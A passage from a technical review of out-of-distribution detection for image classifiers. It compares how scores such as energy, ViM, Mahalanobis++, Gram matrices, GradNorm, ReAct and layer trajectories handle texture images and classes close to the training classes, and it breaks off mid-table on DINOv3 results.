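Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define texture. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues associate texture with repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and suppress it with a filter that leaves strong edges mostly intact. The lines and corners of a hexagonal tiling could largely survive that filter, and a network that responds to them would then appear to rely on "local shape" even though it would still misclassify a tiled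 wall.

Classes also differ considerably in how much they depend on local shape. Burgert and colleagues list corn, spider's web, zebra, guacamole and stone wall among those that depend on it unusually little. The Textures test set includes striped fabrics and cobwebbed surfaces, which can fill an entire image with patterns that resemble zebra and spider's web.

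## How different detector scores respond to texture images

When a classifier confidently labels a striped fabric "zebra", a detector that uses only the logits will probably accept the image as in-distribution. The fabric's features may still be unusual in ways the logits don't reflect, because each logit measures only how far the features point towards one class. In tests on a ResNet-50 in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the energy score, which uses only the logits, accepted 52.4% of the Textures images. ViM, which adds a term computed from the features to the energy score, accepted 14.8%.

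### One class direction and one residual direction

A ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A texture image's features can produce a high logit for one class and also have an unusual component in one of these directions.

Suppose there are only two directions, a class direction and a residual direction. The weight for "honeycomb" is 1 along the class direction, and every class has weight 0 along the residual direction. The other 999 logits are zero. In training photographs of honeycombs, the class component averages 10 and typically varies by 2, while the residual component averages 0 and typically varies by 0.5. The table compares three new images. The scores in its last two columns are explained below.

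| Image | Class component | Residual component | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance | ViM score | GradNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honeycomb photograph | 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Close-up of a honeycomb | 16 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| Tiled wall | 12 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.0 | −18.0 | 26.8 |

The wall has a higher energy score than the ordinary photograph, so any threshold that accepts the photograph also accepts the wall. MSP and the maximum logit also score the wall higher. The wall's residual is only an eighth the size of its class component, but three times the typical size for honeycombs. This residual accounts for 9 of the 10 units of the wall's squared Mahalanobis distance.

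### ViM

ViM, the score that Wang and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, turns the residual into an extra logit. It first moves the origin of feature space to a point $o$ where all the logits are zero, which removes the constants $b$. It then finds the main subspace, the set of directions in which the training features vary most. If the columns of $P$ are these directions, the residual is the part of the feature vector outside them:

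$$h^{\perp}(x) = (I - PP^\top)\,(h(x) - o)$$

The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, becomes the logit of a 1,001st, "virtual" class. The constant is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, so the virtual logit is on the same scale as the real ones. The softmax probability of the virtual class is then

$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert} + \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert}}$$

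A high $p_0$ indicates an OOD image. Only the exponent on the right varies between images, so ranking by $p_0$ amounts to ranking by

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert$$

In the example, the average maximum logit is 10 and the typical residual is 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 20. The ordinary photograph scores 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, the close-up 16 − 20 × 0.8 = 0, and the wall 12 − 20 × 1.5 = −18.

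In the example, no logit depends on the residual direction. In a real network, the residual directions and the directions that don't affect the logits overlap but are not identical, because ViM defines the residual by how the training features vary, not by the last layer's weights. ViM also adds no penalty for an unusual combination of features inside the main subspace.

### Mahalanobis++

The close-up shows a real honeycomb, but its squared Mahalanobis distance (11.6) is larger than the wall's (10.0). Its features have the same proportions as the ordinary photograph's but are 1.6 times as strong, and this extra strength increases the distance.

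Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, scales every feature vector to length 1 before doing anything else. With $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and with class means $\tilde\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\tilde\Sigma$ computed from the scaled training features, the score is

$$S_{\text{Maha++}}(x) = -\min_c\,(z(x)-\tilde\mu_c)^\top\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\tilde\mu_c)$$

After scaling, the honeycomb close-up has the same residual as the ordinary honeycomb photograph, 0.05, and only the wall has a higher one, 0.12.

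The argument for normalising feature vectors is that the Mahalanobis distance assumes every class forms a cloud of the same, roughly Gaussian shape. If the vectors vary a lot in length, each cloud stretches along its own class direction, and a single covariance matrix fits none of them well. Plain Mahalanobis distance worked on small datasets but proved unstable on ImageNet, and normalisation resolved much of the problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites this case as evidence that a detector can fail because of the features it receives, even if its principle is sound.

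Scaling helps some networks more than others. On the 655 OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that it cut the FPR@95 from 93.0% to 74.8% for DINOv3-7B, a very large transformer, but only from 66.7% to 65.0% for EVA02-L.

### Gram matrices

ViM and Mahalanobis++ both use the penultimate features, which are averages over the image. The Gram score, which Sastry and Oore proposed in 2020, instead records which channels respond together, and does so at many depths of the network. For layer $\ell$, let $F_\ell(x)$ be a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. The Gram matrix of order $p$ is

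$$G_\ell^{p}(x) = \left(F_\ell(x)^{p}\,\big(F_\ell(x)^{p}\big)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each entry separately. The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is large if both respond strongly at the same positions. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest responses.

For each class, the method stores the lowest value $m$ and the highest value $M$ that each entry took among training images. A new image with predicted class $c$ incurs a penalty for every entry $g$ outside the range for that class:

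$$\delta(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \le g \le M \\ (m-g)/|m| & \text{if } g < m \\ (g-M)/|M| & \text{if } g > M \end{cases}$$

If the range is 2 to 5, for example, a value of 7 adds a penalty of 0.4. The method sums the penalties in each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average for held-out ID images so that no layer dominates, and adds the results. The score is the negative of this total.

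A Gram matrix sums over positions, so it does not record where features appear in an image. It describes texture, and the first neural style-transfer method used it for that purpose. This may make the score well suited to texture images. A tiled wall can match honeycombs in the few features that determine the "honeycomb" logit and still differ in how edges, colours and gloss occur together. But the detector would accept a surface that reproduced all of these statistics as in-distribution, whatever its shape. The stored ranges are also fragile, because one odd training image can widen them.

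Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the Gram score depends on the classifier's confidence. Averaged over 56 versions of ResNet-50, the score's AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones was 50.0%, which is chance. MSP reached 84.8% on the same task. When the ID images were correctly classified, MSP and Gram detected OOD images about equally well, with AUROCs of 90.7% and 89.7%. When the ID images were misclassified, MSP's AUROC fell to 67.7% and Gram's stayed at 89.7%. A confident wrong prediction for a texture therefore needn't raise the Gram score. The OOD detection results are averages over four kinds of OOD image, so they don't show how well Gram detects textures specifically.

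### Scores from intermediate layers

*A Functional Data Perspective* proposes a simpler way to use many layers. For each layer it computes the mean feature vector $\mu_{\ell,c}$ of every class. It then measures how far the image's features $z_\ell(x)$ extend in the direction of these means, weighting each class by its softmax probability:

$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\frac{z_\ell(x)^\top \mu_{\ell,c}}{\lVert\mu_{\ell,c}\rVert}$$

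For a confident "honeycomb" prediction, this is essentially the resemblance to training honeycombs at each depth. The method divides each value by the largest one found in training, which gives a list of numbers $\bar d_\ell(x)$ called the image's trajectory. The score is the sum of products with the average training trajectory $\bar u$:

$$S_{\text{traj}}(x) = \sum_\ell \bar d_\ell(x)\,\bar u_\ell$$

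Suppose the average trajectory over three layers is (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), a honeycomb has exactly this trajectory, and a tiled wall has (0.3, 0.4, 0.9). The wall scores higher on the last layer alone, 0.9 against 0.7, but the honeycomb scores higher with all three layers, 1.21 against 1.05.

Where a layer produces a grid of cells, the method takes each channel's largest response rather than its average. This may also help with textures, because a surface that fills the frame does not raise the maximum just by covering more cells.

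A test on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, separates the effect of the extra layers from the effect of the formula. With $d_\ell$ from the penultimate layer alone, the FPR@95 was 31.2% on Textures and 21.1% on iNaturalist. With all the layers, it fell to 11.7% on Textures but rose to 34.3% on iNaturalist. Four standard anomaly detectors, applied to the same trajectories in place of the sum of products, also beat the penultimate layer on Textures (16.2% to 26.5%) and did worse on iNaturalist (35.8% to 59.9%), so the pattern seems to come from the layers rather than the formula. Early layers respond to surface detail, which is unusual in many Textures images but probably ordinary in photographs of plants.

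Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested intermediate layers in CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), which places images and text in one space so that they can be compared. CLIP needs no classification layer trained on ImageNet. It compares the image with the names of the 1,000 classes, and the softmax of these similarities gives a maximum probability much like MSP. Meza De la Jara and colleagues applied CLIP's final projection to several layers, computed this maximum $S^{(\ell)}$ for each, and averaged over a set of layers $C$ that always included the last:

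$$S_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell \in C} S^{(\ell)}(x)$$

The selection rule uses no OOD images. For each candidate set, it computes the entropy of a histogram of scores from unlabelled ID images, then keeps the set with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, this cut the FPR@95 on Textures from 57.3% to 25.5% but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a collection of scene photographs. The rule carries this risk because concentrated ID scores can still overlap with the scores of some kinds of OOD image. With ViT-B/32, a slightly coarser encoder, the rate fell on both datasets, from 60.9% to 39.4% on Textures and from 41.0% to 29.0% on SUN.

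Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that no single early layer was reliably better than the last one, and that averaging layers barely helped transformers trained on labelled images. *A Functional Data Perspective* appears to conflict with this. On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, it reports an FPR@95 on Textures of 53.7% for Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer and 20.9% for a trajectory of Mahalanobis scores over all layers. One difference is that Meza De la Jara and colleagues applied the network's final classification layer to early features, which it was not trained on, whereas the trajectory method computes separate reference statistics for each layer. The early layers may well contain useful information that the classification layer cannot extract.

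### GradNorm and activation clipping

GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li proposed in 2021, sounds like a different kind of score, but it reduces to something simple. Imagine training the network to give all 1,000 classes equal probability for the image in question. GradNorm is the size of the resulting gradient for the last layer's weights. The gradient for the weight between feature $i$ and class $c$ is $h_i(x)\,(p_c(x) - 1/1000)$, so the sum of absolute values splits into two factors:

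$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i(x)|\Big)\Big(\sum_c \big|p_c(x) - \tfrac{1}{1000}\big|\Big)$$

GradNorm multiplies the total strength of the features by how far the prediction is from uniform. Unlike ViM, it has no term that penalises an unusual direction. A residual raises the score because it adds to the total strength. In the two-direction example, the wall's GradNorm is 26.8, higher than the ordinary photograph's 20.1.

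GradNorm still does better than energy on real textures, probably because a real network has 2,048 features rather than two. A photograph of an object in its surroundings activates many channels, including some that contribute little to the highest logit. A uniform surface may reach the same logit through fewer channels, which would lower its total activation and therefore its GradNorm.

ReAct, from Sun, Guo and Li (2021), clips every feature at a ceiling $t$ and then computes the energy score as usual:

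$$\bar h_i(x) = \min\big(h_i(x),\,t\big)$$

The ceiling is typically a high percentile of the activations on ID images, such as the 90th. Suppose it is 5. If an OOD image gets a logit of 12 from one channel with activation 40 and weight 0.3, clipping the activation to 5 lowers the logit to 1.5. If an ID image gets the same logit from ten channels, each with activation 4 and weight 0.3, its logit doesn't change.

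ReAct therefore works if OOD images owe their scores to a few extreme activations. Krumpl and colleagues observed the relevant pattern in a standard ResNet-50 with iNaturalist plants. ID images had a nearly constant average activation across the channels, while the plants had lower but more variable ones. (Newer training recipes disturb this pattern, and Krumpl and colleagues saw ReAct's FPR@95 rise from 16.8% to 88.6% under one of them.)

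Textures may not follow the same pattern. A hexagonal surface can activate the same channels as a real honeycomb at high but normal strengths, which clipping does not change. Even if some activations exceed the ceiling, clipping only lowers them to the level of a strong ID activation, so the image's features still resemble those of a good example of the class.

### One ResNet-50, two kinds of OOD image

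*A Functional Data Perspective* tested 13 detectors on one ResNet-50 with a standard accuracy of 75.9%. The table shows results for nine of them on the full Textures set and the iNaturalist plants.

| Detector | FPR@95 on Textures | AUROC on Textures | FPR@95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.2% | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| Maximum logit | 54.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% |
| Energy | 52.4% | 86.7% | 53.7% |
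| ReAct | 51.3% | 88.8% | 17.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.3% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| GradNorm | 32.8% | 90.6% | 26.8% |
| Layer trajectory | 16.8% | 96.3% | 24.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 15.5% | 95.4% | 30.2% |
| ViM | 14.8% | 96.8% | 71.7% |

ReAct and ViM both modify the energy score. ReAct clips activations, which cut energy's errors on plants by two thirds but made almost no difference on textures. ViM adds a residual term, which cut the errors on textures from 52.4% to 14.8% but raised them on plants from 53.7% to 71.7%. In this network, then, textures tend to have large residuals, while plants mostly have residuals no larger than those of in-distribution images.

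Plain Mahalanobis distance seems to detect textures moderately well, but it accepted 94.3% of the plant images as in-distribution, and its AUROC on two sets of scene photographs was close to 50%. The k-nearest-neighbour score, which scales features to length 1, had no such failures. That fits the argument for Mahalanobis++, although the k-nearest-neighbour and plain Mahalanobis scores also differ in other ways.

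Texture images do not have a large residual on every network. On the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, ViM accepted 62.3% of the textures and only 12.6% of the plants, almost the reverse of its results on ResNet-50. Energy accepted 58.5% of the textures on the same ViT, so the residual term made texture detection slightly worse. The nearest-neighbour score also lost most of its advantage, accepting 56.0%. The two-direction explanation shows how a feature score can detect a texture that logit-based scores miss, but whether it does depends on the network.

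Results can differ even between models that are both called ResNet-50. On the copy that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best of 21 detectors accepted 33.7% of Textures images as in-distribution, even though the 21 included ViM and k-nearest neighbours. Differences in training could explain a gap this large, given how sharply ReAct's results varied, but neither paper tests this.

### Stronger backbones

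Better features nearly eliminated errors on the iNaturalist plants but reduced those on Textures by about a third at most. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best FPR@95 for ResNet-50 was 31.4% on plants and 33.7% on Textures. For the seven stronger networks, the best rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.7% on plants and from 21.2% to 28.0% on Textures. EVA02-L, for example, reached 1.2% on plants with ViM and 21.2% on Textures with Mahalanobis++.

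Texture may still be hard for even the best networks, or many of the remaining "errors" may be correct answers. The individual categories in Textures give some support to the second interpretation.

### Honeycombs, stripes and cobwebs

Three of the 47 categories have obvious counterparts among the ImageNet classes. "Honeycombed" corresponds to honeycomb, "striped" to zebra, tiger and tiger cat, and "cobwebbed" to spider web. Each category contains 120 images. *A Functional Data Perspective* examined its trajectory scores for the images in these three categories.

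In the honeycombed category, the energy score accepted 108 of the 120 images and the trajectory score accepted 20, including the real honeycombs mentioned earlier. The paper doesn't count the real honeycombs, which a detector should accept, so the number of errors is unknown for both scores and the drop from 108 to 20 doesn't measure the improvement. If the category contained 40 real honeycombs, for example, the trajectory score would have wrongly rejected at least 20 of them.

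The trajectory score accepted only 16 of the striped images. The paper suggests that recognising an animal depends partly on its head and surroundings, which a piece of striped fabric lacks. However, Burgert and colleagues listed zebra among the classes that depend least on local shape, so the classifier may well label such fabrics "zebra". The two findings are compatible if the stripes are enough for the final prediction but the earlier layers respond differently to the fabric than to a real zebra photograph.

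Most of the cobwebbed texture images resemble ImageNet's photographs of spider webs, and many presumably show spider webs. When a detector rejects one of these spider webs as out-of-distribution, the benchmark scores the mistake as correct.

### How many of the errors are real

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a best FPR@95 of 9.7% for EVA02-L on 288 clean Textures images. These images remained from a sample of 400 after the NINCO team removed the 112 (28%) that contained an object from an ImageNet class.

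As a rough estimate for the full set, if 72% of the images are truly OOD and the detector accepts 9.7% of those, they account for 7.0 points of the 21.2% error rate. The other 14.2 points, about two thirds of the reported errors, come from images that contain a training class. The sample is small, so this share could easily be several points higher or lower, but most of the reported errors on Textures appear not to be real errors.

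A perfect detector, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, would accept about 95% of the contaminated images and none of the others. Its reported FPR@95 would be about 27%, which is worse than the 21.2% for EVA02-L. A detector can score well below 27% on the full set only by rejecting images that show a training class.

With ResNet-50, ViM accepted 14.8% of the Textures images. Even if all of these contained a training class, ViM would still have rejected nearly half of the images with a training class in them. Part of its success on Textures therefore probably comes from a tendency to reject close-ups of surfaces in general, including those of honeycombs and spider webs. ViM may still be the better detector on the truly OOD images, but results on the full test set cannot establish by how much.

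Deleting whole categories leaves most of the contaminated images in place. The four categories that Wang and colleagues removed contain 480 images. If 28% of the full set is contaminated, or about 1,580 images, then at least 1,100 contaminated images remain among the other 5,160. Checking images one by one is slower but much more effective.

Some images would remain ambiguous even then. A close-up of a zebra's flank is ID because it shows a zebra, while a fabric with a zebra print is OOD. If the fur and the print look alike, no score computed from the pixels can classify both correctly.

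## Why classes close to the training classes look familiar to the model

A network trained only to distinguish cats, trucks and airplanes may give dogs and cats almost the same features. Li and colleagues base their criticism of OOD detection on cases like this. Training optimizes a classifier to separate its own classes, and nothing in that objective requires it to learn what separates them from a class outside the training data. A detector that uses the classifier's features or logits may then lack the information needed to reject the new class. Li and colleagues call the resulting errors irreducible, because no change to the scoring rule would remove them.

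### An unseen class inside a known one

Suppose the network learns two features, one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels. Cats average 9 on fur and 0 on wheels, and typically vary by 1 on each. Trucks average 0 on fur and 9 on wheels, and airplanes average 0 and 3.

| Image | Fur | Wheels | Squared distance to the cat average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cat beside a bicycle | 8 | 2 | 5.00 |
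| Dog | 9.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The dog is closer to the cat average than either cat is. If the logit for "cat" is the fur feature, the dog also has the highest logit. Another formula would not help much, because any score can use only these two numbers, and many cats have the same two numbers as the dog.

A third feature, muzzle length, would distinguish the dog from cats. If cats averaged 2 with a typical variation of 0.5, a muzzle length of 6 would add 64 to the dog's squared distance from the cat average. But fur already separates cats from trucks and airplanes, so learning about muzzles would hardly reduce the training error. It would help only if the training classes included something like a fox.

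Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as out-of-distribution, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. A plot of the network's features along their two main directions shows the dogs lying almost entirely on top of the cats.

The result fits the argument, but it doesn't prove that the network discarded the difference between dogs and cats. Two directions are a small part of the feature space, and the classes could differ along another direction that the Mahalanobis distance weights too little. Testing this requires training a classifier on the features, using examples of both the known and the unseen classes.

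In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) did this with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest is an "oracle" because it learns from examples of the unseen classes, which a real detector never has. Garrepalli also trained a second network on all the classes, including the unseen ones, to find out how well the same architecture could do with better features.

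| AUROC for detecting unseen classes | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unseen | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, ordinary network | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle, ordinary network | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 98.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's features contained far more information about the unseen classes than the maximum logit used. They were still missing some information, since training on all ten classes raised the oracle's score by another 8 points. The CIFAR-100 figures are harder to interpret because the oracle reached only 80.9% even after training on the unseen classes. Most of the remaining error must therefore have another cause, such as the difficulty of the images or the limits of the network and the forest.

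Garrepalli explains the missing information with a counting argument. Picking one of $k$ equally likely classes takes $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1.6 bits for three classes and about 10 for 1,000. In principle, a classifier could discard everything else about the image. Real networks evidently keep more than that, or the oracle would have done no better than chance. So a classifier doesn't need to learn the difference between a black-footed cat and a lynx, but it may learn part of it anyway.

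### A linear probe as an upper bound

Li and colleagues made a similar measurement on ImageNet with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's features to separate ID images from OOD ones. They applied it to two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K, and tested it on held-out images. One OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images from classes that do not overlap with the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. Even the probe could not separate ID from OOD images cleanly on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat 100% minus the probe's AUROC as error that no feature-based detector could avoid.

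That claim is too strong, because a linear probe can miss differences that a non-linear score would find. Suppose two training classes lie at −3 and 3 along some direction, and an unseen class lies at 0. Any linear score ranks the unseen class above one training class and below the other, so its AUROC is 50%. Distance from 0 separates the unseen class from both training classes perfectly.

Close classes may often be arranged like this. Late in training, the features of each class tend to contract around their class mean, which is called neural collapse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, argue that images of a close class may then fall between the means of the training classes. Their feature vectors would be shorter than those of ID images, and a detector could measure this difference in length. With hundreds of features, a linear probe has more ways to separate the groups than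 in the one-dimensional example, so it probably misses less. Its AUROC is still only a lower limit on the AUROC of the best possible score.

The probe can also make the features look better than they are. ID and OOD sets often come from different sources, and a probe trained on both can use differences in framing or image processing that are unrelated to the classes. This is less of a problem for ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same parent collection as the ID images.

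### Why a detector cannot choose the right directions

Even if the features contain the difference between a training class and an unseen one, a detector has to find it among hundreds of directions, most of which are irrelevant.

Suppose ID images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions, which is how features look after the rescaling in the Mahalanobis distance. OOD images have the same distribution, shifted by 3 along one direction. A detector that measures only this direction would reach an AUROC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 98%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. But ID images alone don't reveal this direction, so a detector fitted only to them has to use the total distance from their centre.

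| Number of directions | AUROC with the direction known | AUROC from total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% |
| 768 | 98% | 56% |

The shift adds 9 to the average squared distance however many directions there are. But the squared distance of ID images fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 1.4 for one direction and 39 for 768, the number of features in a ViT-B/16. The information is the same in every row, but in the last one the fluctuations in the other 767 directions make the shift hard to detect.

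For shifts of this kind, Balachandran (2026) proves in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the rescaled shift and not on its direction. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore perform much worse than a linear probe. In one of the paper's image experiments, with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours reached 63.5%.

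To measure the effect on ImageNet, Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most relevant directions. They computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear probe. ViM and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data, but they gave the transformers little or no improvement.

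The 32 main directions that worked for one OOD set did not work for others, so a detector can't simply keep the same ones every time. With a ViT-S/16, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of both Textures and iNaturalist clearly worse.

This probably also explains why ViM's emphasis on low-variation directions helped a ResNet-50 on Textures and hurt it on the iNaturalist plants. ImageNet-OOD seems to resemble the plants. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, which removes the extra weight on low-variation directions. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, even though the altered matrix described the ID features less and less accurately.

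Training a model on examples of some out-of-distribution classes does not necessarily teach it the directions it needs to detect others. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". The model learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

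The gap between a probe and a detector may not widen steadily as the unseen classes get closer to the training classes. Balachandran reported that it did in an earlier version of the paper, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and the distance of the OOD data, but later retracted the finding. The distance measure was itself a detection score, and with an independent measure the correlation was −0.035. Most of these tests used text and scanned documents, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet, but they are a reason not to assume that irrelevant directions are a problem only for close classes.

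### Which class, or any class

A classifier can be unsure which of its classes an image belongs to, or unsure whether the image belongs to any of them. Li and colleagues call the first label uncertainty and the second OOD uncertainty. They argue that scores such as MSP measure label uncertainty but are used as if they measured OOD uncertainty.

The difference makes the MSP too low for some ID images and too high for some OOD images. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard and a computer mouse, both ImageNet classes. If their logits are equal, neither can have a softmax probability above 50%, so the MSP is low although the image is clearly ID. Now suppose a network trained only on cars and trucks gives a dog a logit of 8 for truck and 1 for car. The MSP is 99.9% although neither label fits, because softmax only compares the two labels with each other.

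To test the first error, Li and colleagues used human annotations of how many classes each ImageNet picture shows. Pictures with several classes produced much higher label uncertainty than other ID pictures. With only these pictures as the ID images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%.

A tie between two classes does not lower the energy score, since two equal logits of 8 give a score of 8.7, slightly higher than a single 8 would. But when a picture contains several objects, each usually fills less of the frame, and because the network averages its evidence over the frame, every logit is then likely to be lower.

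For the other error, they trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10. It labelled pictures of dogs "truck" with nearly the same distribution of confidence as it gave real trucks. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the "striped" category of Textures, where several logit-based scores performed about as well as chance for networks trained on ImageNet. The networks may still have had the information needed to tell these images apart from the training classes, since the layer-trajectory score rejected most of them.

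A common proposal is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters. This can be done by training several networks and checking where their predictions differ, and it should be high for unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks with more training data, while the number of unseen classes stays the same. They fitted a Bayesian final layer, which represents a range of plausible weights, to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added training images, the range narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights.

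Label uncertainty is still a somewhat useful proxy for whether an image is out-of-distribution, since MSP beats chance on most test sets. But it is unreliable for an unseen class that shares its most distinctive features with a single training class.

What a detector needs is the probability that an image is OOD. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every image,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

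Here $p(x)$ describes how common images like $x$ are overall, and $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ how common they are among OOD images. A model of the training data gives no information about the numerator. Generative models, which learn what the training images look like, have this problem too. Li and colleagues found that an image generator trained on ImageNet could often accurately reconstruct images partly obscured by noise from Textures, a dataset it had never trained on, and that its reconstruction error was a very poor OOD score for that dataset.

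### Missing features and easy features

The familiarity hypothesis offers an explanation for why logit scores can detect out-of-distribution images even if classifiers learn only what separates their own classes. As Garrepalli summarises it, Dietterich and Guyer argued in 2022 that the maximum logit detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

A simplified "lynx" logit might add up three features: 4 for a cat's face, 3 for a spotted coat and 3 for tufted ears. A lynx gets 10. A houseplant has none of these features and gets about 0, so a detector can reject it without having learned anything about plants. A black-footed cat lacks only the tufts and gets 7. A real lynx whose ears are outside the frame also gets 7, so no threshold on the logit can accept this lynx and reject the black-footed cat. The black-footed cat's distinctive features, such as the black soles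 of its feet, don't affect the logit.

The hypothesis explains why far-OOD images are often easy to detect and why close classes are hard. Krumpl and colleagues found that iNaturalist plants produce lower average activations in a ResNet-50 than ID images do, which also fits the hypothesis.

Another of Garrepalli's experiments provides stronger support. Garrepalli trained a network on CIFAR-10 to reconstruct its input image as well as classify it, which forces the features to retain details that classification does not need. The oracle's AUROC rose from 90.5% to 98.3%, so the features now contained nearly all the information needed to detect the unseen classes. The maximum logit's AUROC went from 77.6% to 78.7%, which is within the margin of error. Features can therefore contain information about new classes that has almost no effect on the score.

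Training gives small weights to features that do little to distinguish the known classes, and multiplying by a small weight nearly removes a feature from the logit. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the "attenuation hypothesis" that these suppressed features would help to identify unknown classes. They built a score that uses the features both before and after the multiplication, and found that both contributed to its performance.

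That remedy requires the network to represent the new features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) examines cases where it represents them poorly. It reports that detectors based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies of this kind, and that measuring what the familiar features leave unexplained reduces the number missed.

Dai and colleagues attribute failures on close classes to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on whichever cues are easiest to learn. Their argument differs from Li and colleagues' in that a network may fail to learn features even if they would help with the training classes. For instance, ear tufts help to distinguish a lynx from a leopard. But if coat and colour are enough to tell them apart, the network may learn little about ears and then accept a black-footed cat because of its coat.

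The explanation is plausible, but the main example is weak evidence for it. The example is a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, in which dog is a training class and shark is not. An ordinary network predicted "dog" with 52.9% confidence, and the proposed method, which checks whether the objects in a picture normally occur together, lowered this to 20.8%. But "dog" is a correct label for the picture, and sharks are not a close class to dogs. The familiarity hypothesis predicts the same high confidence, because the dog alone supplies all the familiar features. A better test would use pictures that each show one animal from an unseen class, and compare networks that learned the training classes from different cues.

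### Whether larger models remove the error

Most of the experiments above used networks trained only on images of the training classes. A model pretrained on a much wider range of images is more likely to learn features such as muzzles and ear tufts, which is the main reply to Li and colleagues.

The paper's own results partly support this claim. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR@95 of 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. A linear probe on this DINOv2 model still had an error of over 5%. The best of six ordinary scores performed much worse than the probe, and using the OOD images to choose the relevant directions closed much of that gap.

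Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, give a more optimistic picture. They tested two detectors on features from three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without fine-tuning the networks. Their ID images came from 200 ImageNet classes. The first detector was a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the classes, so it needs no class labels. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to estimate how typical an image is of its local region of feature space.

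| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Base | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
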